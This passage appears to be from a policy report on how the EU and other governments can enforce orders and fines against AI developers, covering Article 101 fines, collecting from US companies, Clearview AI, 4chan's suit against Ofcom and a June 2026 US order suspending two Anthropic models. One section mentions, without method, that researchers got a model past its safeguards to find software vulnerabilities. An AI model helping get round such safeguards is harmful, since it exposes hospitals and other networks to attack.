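A company that builds a model into its own product is usually the provider of the resulting AI system, with its own duties, and can also be liable under other laws. In April 2025 the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told members of the European Parliament that an online platform might breach the DSA by integrating DeepSeek's models, because the models have built-in censorship, according to MLex's *EU services integrating DeepSeek could be violating DSA’s freedom-of-expression rules* (2025). The Amsterdam judge's orders against offering Grok within X also addressed a model's integration into a platform.

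Companies that only use a model may be the easiest of all to influence. A bank in Munich has a licence, a supervisor, auditors and a great deal of money in Germany. It won't tell its staff to use a VPN to reach a prohibited model, because the model is worth much less to it than its licence. Several laws already give authorities a way to stop it:

- **Data protection.** Under the GDPR, a bank or hospital is responsible for the personal data it sends to a model. An authority can order it to stop sending them, whatever the developer does.
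- **Product rules.** If an AI system breaks the AI Act or endangers people, a market surveillance authority can order the companies that distribute or use it to take corrective action, not just its provider. The deadline can be no longer than 15 working days. This power covers systems, so a bank that only has access to a bare model may fall outside it.
- **Financial supervision.** The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act lets supervisors, as a last resort, require banks to suspend a service from a technology company that the EU has designated as critical. The first list, from November 2025, included Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's European cloud companies but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A model bought through one of those clouds might therefore be easier to suspend than the same model bought from its developer.

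Governments are large customers too, and they can restrict what their own staff use without a new law. Australia, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and several European states restricted DeepSeek on official devices in 2025, most of them long before any privacy investigation ended.

Suppose 500 large businesses account for €4 billion of the invented company's €8 billion in annual EU sales. If regulators wrote to all 500, and customers responsible for 95% of that €4 billion stopped buying, the company would lose €3.8 billion a year, nearly half its EU sales. Regulators could cause this loss without locating or blocking 20 million private users.

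Some use would continue. Employees might ask the model for help on their own phones, and the bank's New York branch could keep using it. A bank may also use the model without knowing it if its payroll supplier has built the model into its software. Auditors would have to ask every supplier, and those suppliers' suppliers, which models they used.

Such an order would hurt the customers first. If 400 doctors at a hospital each save half an hour a day because the model drafts their notes, they would lose 200 hours a day without it, the working time of 25 doctors on eight-hour shifts. The hospital could switch to a rival model, perhaps within days if its cloud company sells one. But it would have to test the replacement on its own records before relying on it, and a rushed change could introduce new mistakes. A bank that uses the model to spot fraud would also have to choose between going without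 it for a time and using a replacement it hadn't properly checked.

European rules require banks to plan how they would leave a technology supplier that supports an important function, so losing one should disrupt them less. Hospitals and smaller firms are often less prepared. A regulator could forbid new contracts immediately and give existing customers, for example, six months to move. This delay makes sense if the problem is missing paperwork or poor data handling. If the model is helping people break into hospital networks, the regulator would do better to have the dangerous function turned off first, because six months is a long time to leave it running.

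## Fining a US developer and collecting the money

Orders to internet providers and business customers reduce a developer's sales, but they don't punish it for disobeying. The Commission can do that by fining the provider of a general-purpose model directly under Article 101 of the AI Act.

### What Article 101 allows

The maximum in the European Commission's *Article 101* is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must find that the provider, intentionally or negligently, did at least one of these things:

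- broke the rules of the Act that apply to it;
- ignored a request for documents or information, or gave an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer;
- denied the Commission access to a model it wanted to evaluate;
- failed to carry out a measure that the Commission requested under Article 93, such as a withdrawal.

The invented company's turnover is €40 billion, so 3% is €1.2 billion. The €15 million figure applies only to providers with a turnover below €500 million. A start-up with sales of €50 million could in theory owe €15 million, or 30% of its sales.

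Article 101 has no lower maximum fine for providers that withhold information or refuse access to a model, although Christoph gives one of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* lists that maximum under Article 99, where it applies to misleading information that companies give to national authorities or to the bodies that certify products. The invented company would therefore risk a fine of €1.2 billion, not €400 million, if it ignored the Commission's questions. A lower maximum would also have been a strange choice, since a developer could have cut its possible fine by two-thirds by hiding a serious problem instead of admitting it.

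Article 99 also sets a higher maximum fine, 7% of turnover or €35 million, for practices that the Act bans, as Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII* shows. Those bans concern AI systems, so if the invented company's own chatbot broke one, the maximum fine would be €2.8 billion.

These are maximum fines. When setting the amount, the Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the provider has made, including those in a code of practice.

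Basing the maximum fine on the preceding year's revenue helps companies that are growing fast. Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion limits any fine in 2026 to about $138 million. The company then took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra. If its fourth-quarter revenue only matches its third, the Commission could raise the maximum about elevenfold, to about $1.5 billion, by waiting until January 2027 to impose the fine.

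### Whether the Commission can charge by the day

Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission can charge a very large platform up to 5% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it disobeys. The AI Act doesn't seem to allow daily penalties for AI models. Article 101 lists what the Commission must consider when it fixes "the fine or periodic penalty payment", and the Commission's procedural regulation of July 2026 mentions such payments in its time limits. But neither text empowers the Commission to impose them or sets an amount. The phrase may be left over from a draft or from another EU law. A court would be unlikely to accept a daily penalty based only on these mentions, because EU law requires a clear legal basis for any punishment.

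For the invented company, 5% of daily turnover would be about €5.5 million, or €2 billion over a year. A daily penalty also keeps growing until the company complies. In 2004 the Commission fined Microsoft €497 million for abusing its market power and ordered it to give rivals the technical information they needed to work with Windows. It found Microsoft too slow to comply and charged it €280.5 million in 2006, at €1.5 million a day. In 2008, after Microsoft had supplied the information, the Commission added €899 million, which a court later cut to €860 million.

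The Commission would have to adopt a new decision each time it fined a model provider. It can't punish a company twice for the same period of disobedience, but it could fine the company again for continuing to disobey afterwards, and a fresh Article 93 request would strengthen its case. Each fine would require the full fining procedure, so more than one a year seems unlikely.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine. If the conduct is continuing, the five years start only when the conduct stops.

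### From the decision to the money

Collecting a fine inside the EU follows a well-worn path, because the EU treaties set out the same steps for every fine the Commission imposes on a company:

1. The Commission adopts a decision that names who must pay and how much.
2. The company has two months to challenge the decision in the EU's General Court. A challenge doesn't suspend the debt, but the Commission normally accepts a bank guarantee in place of payment while the case runs. Under Article 101, the EU courts can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.
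3. If the company neither pays nor gives a guarantee, the Commission takes its decision to a member state where the company has property. A national authority checks only that the document is genuine, and the local courts and bailiffs then treat it like an unpaid court judgment.
4. The Commission has five years to collect, counted from when the decision becomes final. According to the European Commission's regulation, each attempt to collect starts the five years again, so the debt can follow the company for decades.

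What bailiffs can seize depends on how the company has arranged its business. They can take money from a European subsidiary's account only if the decision names the subsidiary. In competition cases the Commission often names parent and subsidiary together, on the theory that they are one business, but Article 101 of the AI Act mentions only the provider, and a developer would contest a wider reading. If the decision names only the parent, a court can still seize the parent's shares in the subsidiary. The parent's own bank accounts are simpler to seize, but the company can empty them within hours. Servers in Frankfurt are worth seizing only if the company owns them.

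Customers' unpaid bills are probably the best target. A German court can order the Munich bank to pay its next invoice to the authorities instead of the developer. The invented company's 500 largest business customers in the EU pay it €4 billion a year. If they pay a month in arrears, they owe about €330 million at any time, and by diverting those payments the Commission could collect the whole €1.2 billion in under four months. The company could respond by demanding payment in advance, so that nobody owed it anything, but many customers would hesitate to prepay a supplier that was openly defying the EU.

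A cloud company may also hold the money, since Amazon and Google collect much of what Anthropic's customers owe. A European court could order the cloud company to hand over what it owes the developer. This is much easier if the company's European subsidiary owes the money than if its American parent does.

### Why American courts won't collect the fine

If the invented company had closed its European accounts and its customers prepaid into a bank in New York, the Commission would need an American court to collect the fine. For two centuries, American courts have refused to collect other countries' penalties. Chief Justice John Marshall stated the rule in 1825, in a case about a captured slave ship: "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another."

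In *Huntington v Attrill* (1892), the Supreme Court held that a law is penal if it punishes a wrong against the public rather than compensating somebody for an injury. The case concerned a New York law that made company officers liable for the company's debts if they signed false statements about its finances. A creditor won a judgment against a director under this law and tried to collect in Maryland. The Maryland courts thought the law was penal, but the Supreme Court disagreed because the money went to a creditor as a private remedy. A Commission fine is plainly penal under this test, because it goes into the EU's budget and exists to deter.

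Most American states have since written the rule into their statutes. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, published one on foreign money judgments in 1962 and a revised version in 2005. California and Delaware, where many AI developers are based or incorporated, have adopted the 2005 version. That version makes a foreign court's award of damages fairly easy to collect, but it excludes any part of a judgment that is for taxes or "a fine or other penalty". If a foreign court ordered a developer to pay a victim €5 million in compensation and also fined it €10 million, an American court could enforce the compensation and leave out the fine.

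The model law also covers only court judgments, and the Commission is not a court. Judges may still recognise judgments outside the statute as a courtesy to another legal system, but the older rule against penalties then applies. Congress could make an exception. It already has for some foreign orders that confiscate the proceeds of crime, if the attorney general approves the request, but that exception doesn't cover a regulator's fine.

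Private claimants have a better chance of collecting. In 2016 a federal appeals court in California held that a French award of €2 million against an art publisher wasn't a penalty, because it was meant to compensate the owner of the rights. The publisher had disobeyed an order about photographs of Picasso's works. Offlimits might make the same argument for the Amsterdam penalties against xAI, though a judge could answer that the penalties are meant to force compliance rather than compensate for a loss.

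### Clearview AI

Clearview AI is an example of a fined company with nothing in Europe to seize. The American company copies photographs of faces from public websites into a database that its customers, mostly police forces and other government agencies, search to identify people. In 2022 the data protection authorities of Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not shown that it was complying, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The fines total about €96 million.

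Clearview does not appear to have paid any of it. The company says it has no offices or customers in the EU and isn't subject to EU law, and it called the Dutch decision unenforceable. The Dutch authority responded that it would examine whether Clearview's directors were personally liable. In October 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers. These steps could expose managers to arrest or a personal claim if they visit Europe, but pose little risk otherwise.

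In the UK, Clearview went to court instead of ignoring the regulator. The Information Commissioner fined it £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered it to stop collecting UK residents' images, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). Clearview argued that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction, and the First-tier Tribunal agreed in October 2023, as 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment* recounts. The tribunal accepted that the law could reach a foreign company like Clearview, but held that it did not cover the company's type of activity.

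The Upper Tribunal reversed this on 6 October 2025, confirming in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025) that the Commissioner could issue both the order and the fine. But the First-tier Tribunal still had to hear Clearview's objections to the substance of the case (A&O Shearman, *Upper Tribunal finds in favour of ICO in appeal against First-tier Tribunal*). In December the Upper Tribunal gave Clearview permission to appeal to the Court of Appeal on jurisdiction.

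The British litigation is about whether Britain can apply its law to the company (jurisdiction to prescribe). If the Commissioner wins every remaining stage, it will have a valid claim against a company whose money is in the United States, where courts generally do not enforce foreign penalties. The message board 4chan has also relied on its American location to refuse to pay Ofcom's fines.

Sweden's data protection authority had more success when it fined a user of Clearview. In 2021 it ordered the Swedish police to pay 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, because officers had used Clearview without authorisation. The authority needed no help from the United States to collect from a Swedish public body.

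### Companies with large European businesses

Large US technology companies usually fight fines in court and pay if they lose. When the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service, Google gave a bank guarantee and litigated for seven years. It lost its final appeal in September 2024 and paid. Ireland's data protection authority fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023. Meta appealed, and the authority can't collect a fine until a court has upheld or confirmed it.

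Neither company could have acted like Clearview without putting billions of euros in European advertising revenue at risk. OpenAI and Anthropic are in a similar position because they have Irish subsidiaries and many European customers. A frontier developer would therefore probably pay eventually, though that could take most of a decade, and it might consider the fine worth paying.

### When defiance costs less than obedience

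If the hypothetical company obeys an order to withdraw its main model and loses all its EU sales, it gives up €2 billion a year in profit, a 25% margin on those sales. If it keeps selling, it keeps that profit and pays a fine of at most €1.2 billion, which leaves it at least €800 million better off in the first year. It would be €2 billion better off in each later year if the Commission never fined it again.

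Even if the Commission imposed the maximum fine every year, obeying would still cost the company more than paying. The Commission would have to impose the fine about every seven months to take away all the profit. Combining fines with pressure on customers changes the calculation. The fourth row of this table assumes that regulators persuade large business customers to stop buying, which costs the company the €3.8 billion in sales from the earlier example. The last row assumes that blocking also halves the company's other €4 billion of EU sales.

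| What the EU does | EU profit the company keeps in a year | Fine that year | Result of defying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines it once (first year) | €2 billion | €1.2 billion | €800 million gain |
| Fines it once (later years) | €2 billion | None | €2 billion gain |
| Fines it every year | €2 billion | €1.2 billion | €800 million gain |
| Fines it every year, and large customers leave | €1.05 billion | €1.2 billion | €150 million loss |
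| Does all this and blocks half of other sales | €550 million | €1.2 billion | €650 million loss |

Driving away customers without a fine would not be enough either, because the company would still earn €1.05 billion a year by defying the order. It would also make a fine harder to collect, because customers who leave no longer owe the company money. The Commission would therefore do well to seize their unpaid bills before encouraging them to leave.

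The table leaves out some of the ways defiance would hurt the developer, such as losing the Frankfurt servers or the trust of banks and hospitals that might otherwise have become customers. Its figures also favor the Commission, since they are calculated as if it imposed the maximum fine every time and collected it promptly.

Obeying costs the company much less if it can fix the problem and return to the market. An absence as long as ChatGPT's four weeks in Italy would cost the invented company about €150 million in lost profit. Any absence shorter than about seven months would cost less than one maximum fine, not counting the repairs. The order to retrain the model in the earlier example cost €620 million in its first year, about half the maximum fine. A single fine may therefore be enough to enforce an order to repair a model, even though it is too small to enforce a permanent withdrawal.

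### The calculation with Anthropic's figures

The comparison doesn't depend on the size of the company, because the cost of obeying and the maximum fine are both shares of its turnover. The cost of obeying is the EU's share of sales multiplied by the profit margin on those sales. In the invented example, that is 20% × 25%, or 5% of worldwide turnover a year, against a maximum fine of 3%.

According to Anthropic's share prospectus, only about a third of its 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, so the EU's share must be smaller. If the EU accounted for half of that foreign revenue, or a sixth of the total, a maximum fine would exceed a year's lost EU profit whenever the profit margin was below 18%.

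Anthropic's margins fall on both sides of that line. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports an operating profit of $974 million on revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, a margin of about 8%, and an operating loss of $567 million on $17.0 billion in the third, a margin of about minus 3%. Excluding employees' share awards and charitable donations, Sacra puts the margins at 19% and 15%. The company could easily afford the fine in any case. Its cash, short-term investments and available credit came to $146.6 billion at the end of September, roughly a hundred times the likely maximum fine for 2027.

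The prospectus also warns investors about regulators in broad terms. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a warning that the company's views on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action". *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the prospectus also warns that strict Western rules could help competitors in less regulated countries, and that Beijing could limit access to US models. None of these warnings gives a figure for an EU fine or withdrawal.

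Average margins are a rough guide to what Anthropic would lose by leaving the EU, because many of its costs would remain. Rijo reports commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for computing, which Anthropic would still owe if Europeans stopped using Claude. Losing a European customer could therefore reduce its profit by much more than 15% or 19% of what the customer paid. But in the third quarter Anthropic was short of computing capacity and spent $5 billion on short-term rentals that cost far more than its long-term contracts. If it had to leave the EU during such a shortage, it could cancel some rentals or sell the freed capacity to customers elsewhere, so a withdrawal order might cost it little.

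## How US courts and the US government respond

American courts won't collect a foreign fine, so a developer with no money abroad could ignore one. Some developers would still like a ruling, for instance because investors may want to know whether a €1.2 billion claim against the company is worth anything. The developer can ask a federal court to declare that the foreign order has no force in the United States.

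A declaration protects only the developer's assets in the United States. If the invented company won a declaration against a Commission fine, European courts could still seize money that its European customers owed it. A declaration is also hard to get, because the developer must show that the court has power over the foreign party and that there is a live dispute. A foreign party that is part of a government will usually be immune.

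### Yahoo's suit against two French groups

In 2000 LICRA (a French anti-racism group) and a union of Jewish students sued Yahoo in Paris because people in France could see Nazi memorabilia for sale on its American auction site. The judge ordered Yahoo to block access to those auctions from France or pay 100,000 francs (about €15,000) a day. In January 2001 Yahoo banned most such items from its auctions everywhere, and said the French case was not the reason. By then it had sued the two groups in California.

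A federal judge ruled for Yahoo in November 2001, holding that enforcing the French order in an American court would violate the First Amendment's free speech protections. An appeals court overturned the ruling in January 2006 and dismissed the case by six votes to five, without deciding the free speech question. Three of the six judges in the majority thought the California court had no power over the French groups. The other three thought the dispute wasn't ready to be decided, because Yahoo had changed its rules and the groups had not tried to collect penalties. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that May.

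*Yahoo v LICRA* is therefore a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. It helps developers on one point, since eight of the eleven judges agreed that a California court could hear a claim against the French groups. xAI could cite that in a suit against Offlimits, which won the Amsterdam judgment on Grok. But unless Offlimits demanded a penalty payment, a judge might well call the suit premature. Google faced fewer obstacles in California after *Equustek*, partly because Equustek did not defend the case.

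### 4chan's suit against Ofcom

The British regulator Ofcom started writing to 4chan in 2025 under the Online Safety Act. 4chan had advertised more than 20 million monthly visitors, about 7% of them British, according to a court opinion quoted in Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026). In August 2025, 4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, asked a federal court in Washington to stop Ofcom from applying the Act to them.

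Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed 4chan and Kiwi Farms' suit against Ofcom on 15 September 2026. Foreign governments and their agencies are immune from most lawsuits in the United States, and he found that Ofcom qualified. The law has an exception for commercial activity, but he considered Ofcom's conduct regulatory (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*). He wrote that the forums were using American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield". He did not decide whether Ofcom had violated their rights.

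The opinion nevertheless includes remarks that favor 4chan. Contreras observed that Ofcom would probably need an American court to collect anything, and that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution and need not enforce penal ones. These remarks don't bind other judges, but in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, Byrne (2026), who is 4chan's lawyer, treats them as settling the matter.

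Ofcom's fines against 4chan total £546,000. Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee in October that if foreign courts got in the way, Ofcom might at some point have to accept that it could not recover the money. She also said that companies had paid only two of the eleven fines Ofcom had issued under the Act, according to a report quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026). Four of the fined sites had blocked British users, and three were running unchanged.

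However, unpaid fines are a poor measure of how many companies obey. Byrne writes that Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms and that only four, all his clients, refused. A site that blocks British users without paying its fine has also given Ofcom part of what it wanted.

An AI developer that sued the European Commission in a US court would probably lose on immunity grounds, as 4chan did. In 2014 a federal appeals court in New York treated the European Community, the EU's predecessor, as an agency of foreign states under the immunity law. The developer would have to wait for the Commission to bring a case in an American court, which it has little reason to do.

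### Where the First Amendment helps

If a foreign regulator tried to enforce an order in the United States, the developer could rely on the First Amendment as well as the rule against collecting penalties. Contreras cited a 1995 decision in which a federal court refused to enforce a British judgment because it conflicted with free speech. The SPEECH Act, which Congress passed in 2010, prevents American courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that fall short of First Amendment standards, but it doesn't cover other kinds of order.

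The argument is strongest against an order about what a model may tell Americans. If China ordered a US developer to stop its chatbot from discussing the Tiananmen killings with users in Ohio, no American judge would enforce the order. But courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's answers are speech, or whose speech they are. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a case about a teenager's death declined to hold, at that early stage, that the output of Character.AI's chatbots was speech. A developer facing a foreign order might do better to rely on its users' right to receive information.

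An order that covers only the ordering state's own users is harder to challenge in US courts. Some of the appeal judges in the Yahoo case doubted that the Constitution gives an American company any right to break French law in France. A developer would struggle to explain how a withdrawal from the EU market restricted American speech.

Orders about dangerous capabilities are largely untested. Suppose the Commission required the invented company to stop its model from writing programs that break into hospital networks, and the company could comply only by changing the model for Americans too. American courts have treated computer code as speech since the encryption disputes of the 1990s. But in 2001 an appeals court in New York upheld an order against posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did. A judge could treat a working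 attack program the same way.

Whether the weights themselves are speech is even less certain. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear but recommends building free speech protections into any licensing system regardless. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left even the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. A developer that publishes weights probably has a better free speech argument than one that sells access to a hosted model, because publishing a file is closer to publishing a book.

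### Tariffs, visa bans and bills

The president and Congress can go further than the courts because they can put pressure on the country that issued the order. On 21 February 2025, President Trump signed a memorandum on what its title calls "overseas extortion and unfair fines and penalties". In it, he threatened tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes, fines and regulations that burden American companies. He also told officials to examine whether EU or British rules push those companies to develop products in ways that undermine free speech. The memorandum itself imposed no tariffs.

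The measures that followed were a mixture of threats and action:

| Date | Measure | Threatened or done |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | An extra 40% tariff on many Brazilian goods, partly because of Brazilian orders against US social media companies | Done. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the emergency law behind it does not authorise tariffs |
| August 2025 | Tariffs and limits on chip exports for countries with digital taxes or rules | Threatened |
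| September 2025 | A trade investigation of the EU after it fined Google €2.95 billion over advertising technology | Threatened |
| December 2025 | Fees or restrictions on European service companies, with SAP, Spotify and the AI developer Mistral among those named | Threatened |
| December 2025 | Visa bans on five Europeans | Done |

None of the three threats in the table had turned into a measure by the end of 2025.

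The people barred in December included Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, and Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Ahmed lives in the United States, and a judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him. A visa ban does little harm to the country issuing an order compared with a tariff, but it affects individuals, and an official might consider that before signing an order.

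In August 2025 the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, warned 13 technology companies by letter that censoring Americans or weakening their privacy and security to satisfy foreign governments might break US law. He didn't object to blocks that affected only Europeans, but his warning added a legal risk in the US for companies considering whether to apply a European change worldwide.

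Congress is considering stronger protection. R Street Institute's *How the GRANITE Act Fights Foreign Censorship of Americans* (2026) describes a bill that would:

- forbid federal and state courts to enforce any foreign judgment, fine, order or demand based on a "foreign censorship law";
- remove foreign governments' immunity in these cases;
- let the American target ask a federal court to declare the foreign judgment unenforceable, but not award damages.

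That would have removed the immunity that defeated 4chan. According to Byrne, a separate bill, the HOMEFRONT Act, would also remove immunity. Both were still before Congress in October. Wyoming legislators introduced a tougher version of the GRANITE Act this year, with damages of $1 million per violation or 10% of the defendant's American revenue. R Street, which supports the federal bill, thinks damages that large would attract opportunistic lawsuits and that no single state could deter the Commission or Ofcom.

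The GRANITE Act would not stop a developer from obeying a foreign order. It also might not cover many AI orders, because its definition of a censorship law concerns restrictions on expression and required disclosures that would discourage expression. A Chinese order restricting a model's political answers would easily qualify. An order to withdraw a model because of its hacking ability probably wouldn't, unless the court accepted that the model's output was speech.

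### Whether foreign governments gave way

Two governments clearly changed course in 2025. Canada dropped its digital services tax at the end of June, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Britain narrowed a secret January order that required Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, including those of users abroad. In August the US director of national intelligence said Britain had agreed to withdraw the demand, and the *Financial Times* reported in October that a new order covered only British users.

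The Apple case is a better guide than Canada's retreat to what might happen with an AI model. American pressure seems to have removed foreign users from the Apple order, but not British users. Canada's retreat concerned a tax, and few other governments are as exposed to American pressure as Canada, which sends about three-quarters of its exports to the United States.

Regulators mostly continued with orders limited to their own markets. The Commission delayed its Google fine for a few days, reportedly because its trade commissioner worried about tariffs, then imposed it. It fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act in December 2025 and opened its Grok investigation a month after the visa bans. Ofcom imposed most of its fines on 4chan in March 2026, while 4chan's suit was pending.

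This record could miss cases in which pressure worked. A regulator that drops a case or chooses a smaller fine because it fears tariffs usually doesn't say so. It's also hard to tell whether US pressure led the EU to postpone its rules for high-risk AI systems, because European companies had lobbied for a delay too.

The Commission usually replies that its rules apply equally to every company that sells in the EU, wherever it is based. There is good evidence for this. Ireland fined TikTok, whose parent company is Chinese, €530 million in May 2025 for sending Europeans' data to China, and Italy lifted its order against ChatGPT while its order against DeepSeek still stood. The AI Act's threshold for systemic risk also applies to the French company Mistral.

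American officials answer that rules for the largest companies mostly affect American ones. That is true of the EU's rules for large platforms, but the reason is that most of the largest companies are American. A French developer with OpenAI's European sales would face the same duties. The argument that the rules treat all companies equally is a weaker reply to Americans who complain that a European order has changed their own service, because they would be no better off if the order had changed Mistral's service too.

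### The US order of June 2026

The US government objects to foreign restrictions, but it has also forced an American developer to withdraw two models. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System*, Conner (2026) asks which models the government's unpublished framework covers. An executive order of 2 June had called for a voluntary arrangement in which developers could give the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before release, and had expressly ruled out a mandatory licence.

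On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Officials tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, according to an Axios report cited in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

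At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The department was using export controls, which govern the supply of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners, to bar all foreign nationals from using either model. The ban applied even inside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer (2026).

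Anthropic could have blocked foreign countries by internet address, but that would have missed foreign nationals inside the United States, such as a Canadian engineer in Seattle. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Transformer argues that the government wanted the models blocked for Americans too and knew that Anthropic would turn them off for everyone. That seems plausible, since an official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own computer security.

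*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help test them, and computing capacity.

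#### What Washington could compel

Commerce was acting inside the United States, so the *Lotus* rule did not restrict it. Its officials didn't have to find European bank accounts or persuade internet providers, because the invented company, its managers and most of its servers were within reach of US law. Anyone who wilfully breaks US export controls can face up to 20 years in prison. The company could treat a fine of 3% of turnover as a cost of staying in Europe, but its managers are unlikely to risk prison.

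The order also covered access through other companies. The letter that lifted it, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), refers to exports, re-exports and transfers within a country. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned businesses to check their own software for the models, because letting foreign staff use a sales tool that automatically sent requests to Fable 5 could break the rules. The Commission would have trouble extending an Article 93 request to a cloud reseller.

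Commerce could therefore remove a model from the EU more quickly and completely than the Commission could, but it could not remove the capability. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic stood to benefit from that finding, but if the finding is right, attackers had little need for Fable 5 for that task.

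The directive's effect was also broader than its legal basis, since Americans lost access to the models even though export controls concern foreigners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute. The company negotiated instead of suing, so no court ruled on its objections.

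OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model later in June at the government's request and received approval for a broad release on 8 July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues that the export controls, the GPT-5.6 limits and the unpublished framework together amount to licensing that Congress never authorised. The think tank often criticises the administration, but its description is fair, because a developer that saw Anthropic lose its best models on a Friday evening is unlikely to regard the next request as voluntary.

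#### What happened to foreign customers

Foreign customers lost Fable 5 when Americans did and could do little about it. Older Claude models still worked, so a bank in Munich could switch to one. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the US government because its Canadian teams had lost access. Mythos 5 began to return on 26 June, first to American organisations. Four days later, Anthropic was still talking to the government about access for its international partners.

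Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, reports that politicians as different as Gabriel Attal in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands immediately responded to the order by calling for Europe to control its own AI. The order probably also weakened the American complaint about foreign interference, because European officials can now point out that only the US government has taken a frontier model away from users worldwide.

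### Asking Washington to act

The United States could also agree to use the same powers to help an ordering state. Suppose the Commission's tests showed that the hypothetical company's model could break into hospital networks, and the company refused to fix it. The Commission could send the results to the US government, and the Commerce Department could write to the company the same day.

The US government would be most likely to cooperate with an EU order if the model also threatened Americans, for example by helping people hack computers or make biological weapons. It would almost certainly refuse to enforce limits on political speech, and it has little reason to help enforce an order over a missing copyright policy. A private technical warning would probably work better than a public order, because the administration could act on it without appearing to obey the EU.

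No agreement obliges the United States to carry out such a request. Mutual legal assistance treaties help prosecutors obtain evidence abroad, and the 2019 Hague convention on foreign judgments covers civil and commercial disputes, not regulators' orders. Competition law offers a closer model. Under agreements from 1991 and 1998, the EU and the United States can each ask the other to act against anti-competitive conduct in the other's territory. In 1997 the US Justice Department asked the European Commission to investigate whether European airlines were favouring their own booking system, Amadeus, over its American rival Sabre. Air France eventually agreed to treat Sabre equally. Such formal requests have been rare, and the authority that receives one can refuse.

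For AI, the evidence could reach the US government through government testing bodies. The United States, the UK, the EU, Japan and six other members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024 to work on testing methods. The network, since renamed to emphasise measurement, has no power to restrict a model. But its American member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs export controls, so a warning from the UK's AI Security Institute could reach that department quickly. The June order started with a report from a private company's researchers, so a foreign government's test results should carry at least as much weight.

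The foreign government that issued the order would have to accept whatever remedy the US government chose. The Commerce Department, for example, might block foreign access to the model but leave it running for Americans. That would satisfy the European Commission if it only wanted the model out of the EU. But blocking foreign access would not stop an American hacker from using the model to attack a hospital in Lyon.

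Sharing the evidence could also be difficult. The AI Act lets the Commission give confidential information to foreign regulators only if they have agreed to protect it. Conner says it is still unclear whether the new US framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. The British institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. If the framework ended that kind of access, foreign testers might not see a dangerous model until it was released.

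## Training runs and unreleased models in the United States

A withdrawal order stops a developer from supplying a model to customers in the ordering state, so it has no effect on a model that has no customers yet. On the day the Commission ordered the invented company to withdraw its main model from the EU, engineers in Virginia could keep training that model's successor.

### What a developer keeps when it leaves a market

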